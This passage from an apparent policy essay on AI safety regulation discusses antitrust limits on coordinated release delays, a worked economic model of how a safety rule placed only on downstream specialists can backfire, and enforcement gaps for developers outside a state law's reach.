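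The antitrust risk depends on what firms agree to do. Sharing test methods or warnings about attacks is much easier to defend than setting release dates together. Developers can ask competition authorities for guidance in advance, or a legislature can impose the same delay on all of them. A minimum participation rule doesn't solve the problem, because a pact to delay releases looks even more like a cartel if it takes effect only when every major competitor has signed.

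### How a weak rule can backfire

Putting a duty on the wrong firm can make products less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. The developer first chooses a safety level, β₀, and the specialist then raises it to a final level, β₁. Safer products earn more, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

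A simple version of their equations shows what can go wrong. Suppose both firms have the same costs and split the revenue equally. With suitable units, the developer's profit is β₁ − β₀², and the specialist's is β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

| Rule | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The specialist must reach 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
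| The developer must reach 0.6 and the specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.5 to safety, for a total of 1.0. If a rule requires only the specialist to bring safety to 0.8, the developer can add nothing and let the specialist supply all of it. The developer's profit then rises from 0.75 to 0.80, while final safety falls to 0.8. The specialist stays in business because it still makes a small profit. When both firms have to meet a suitable standard, neither can leave safety entirely to the other, and safety and both firms' profits rise.

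Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over how to split the revenue, and find that weak rules on specialists alone still backfire in a wide range of cases. This happens only if the developer would have invested something in safety without the rule, and the specialist would have made a profit. The model also assumes that everyone obeys the rule, that safer products earn more, and that specialists can add whatever safety is missing. The last assumption is more plausible for a medical chatbot than for an AI system that can help someone build a weapon.

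The three state laws avoid this problem because they apply to the developers of advanced models. In a numerical example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a rule on the developer alone improved safety slightly in all three uses. Rules on both the developer and the specialists improved it more, because the developer-only rule set no minimum for the specialists.

### Firms beyond a law's reach

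New York's threshold leaves out developers with less than $500 million in revenue, including any that build a dangerous model cheaply. A foreign developer with no office or paying customers in a state might also ignore its law, as obscure makers of image generators can ignore labelling rules. These gaps matter most for weakest-link measures, which fail if even one developer doesn't comply, such as withholding a dangerous capability.

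The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, and the OECD found very few factories that had moved abroad to escape its controls. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerant, although some was smuggled, but they can't stop people from downloading a model that its developer has put online. Trade limits on careless AI developers would therefore have to apply mainly to things that are easier to withhold, such as advanced chips, rented computing power and access to paying customers.
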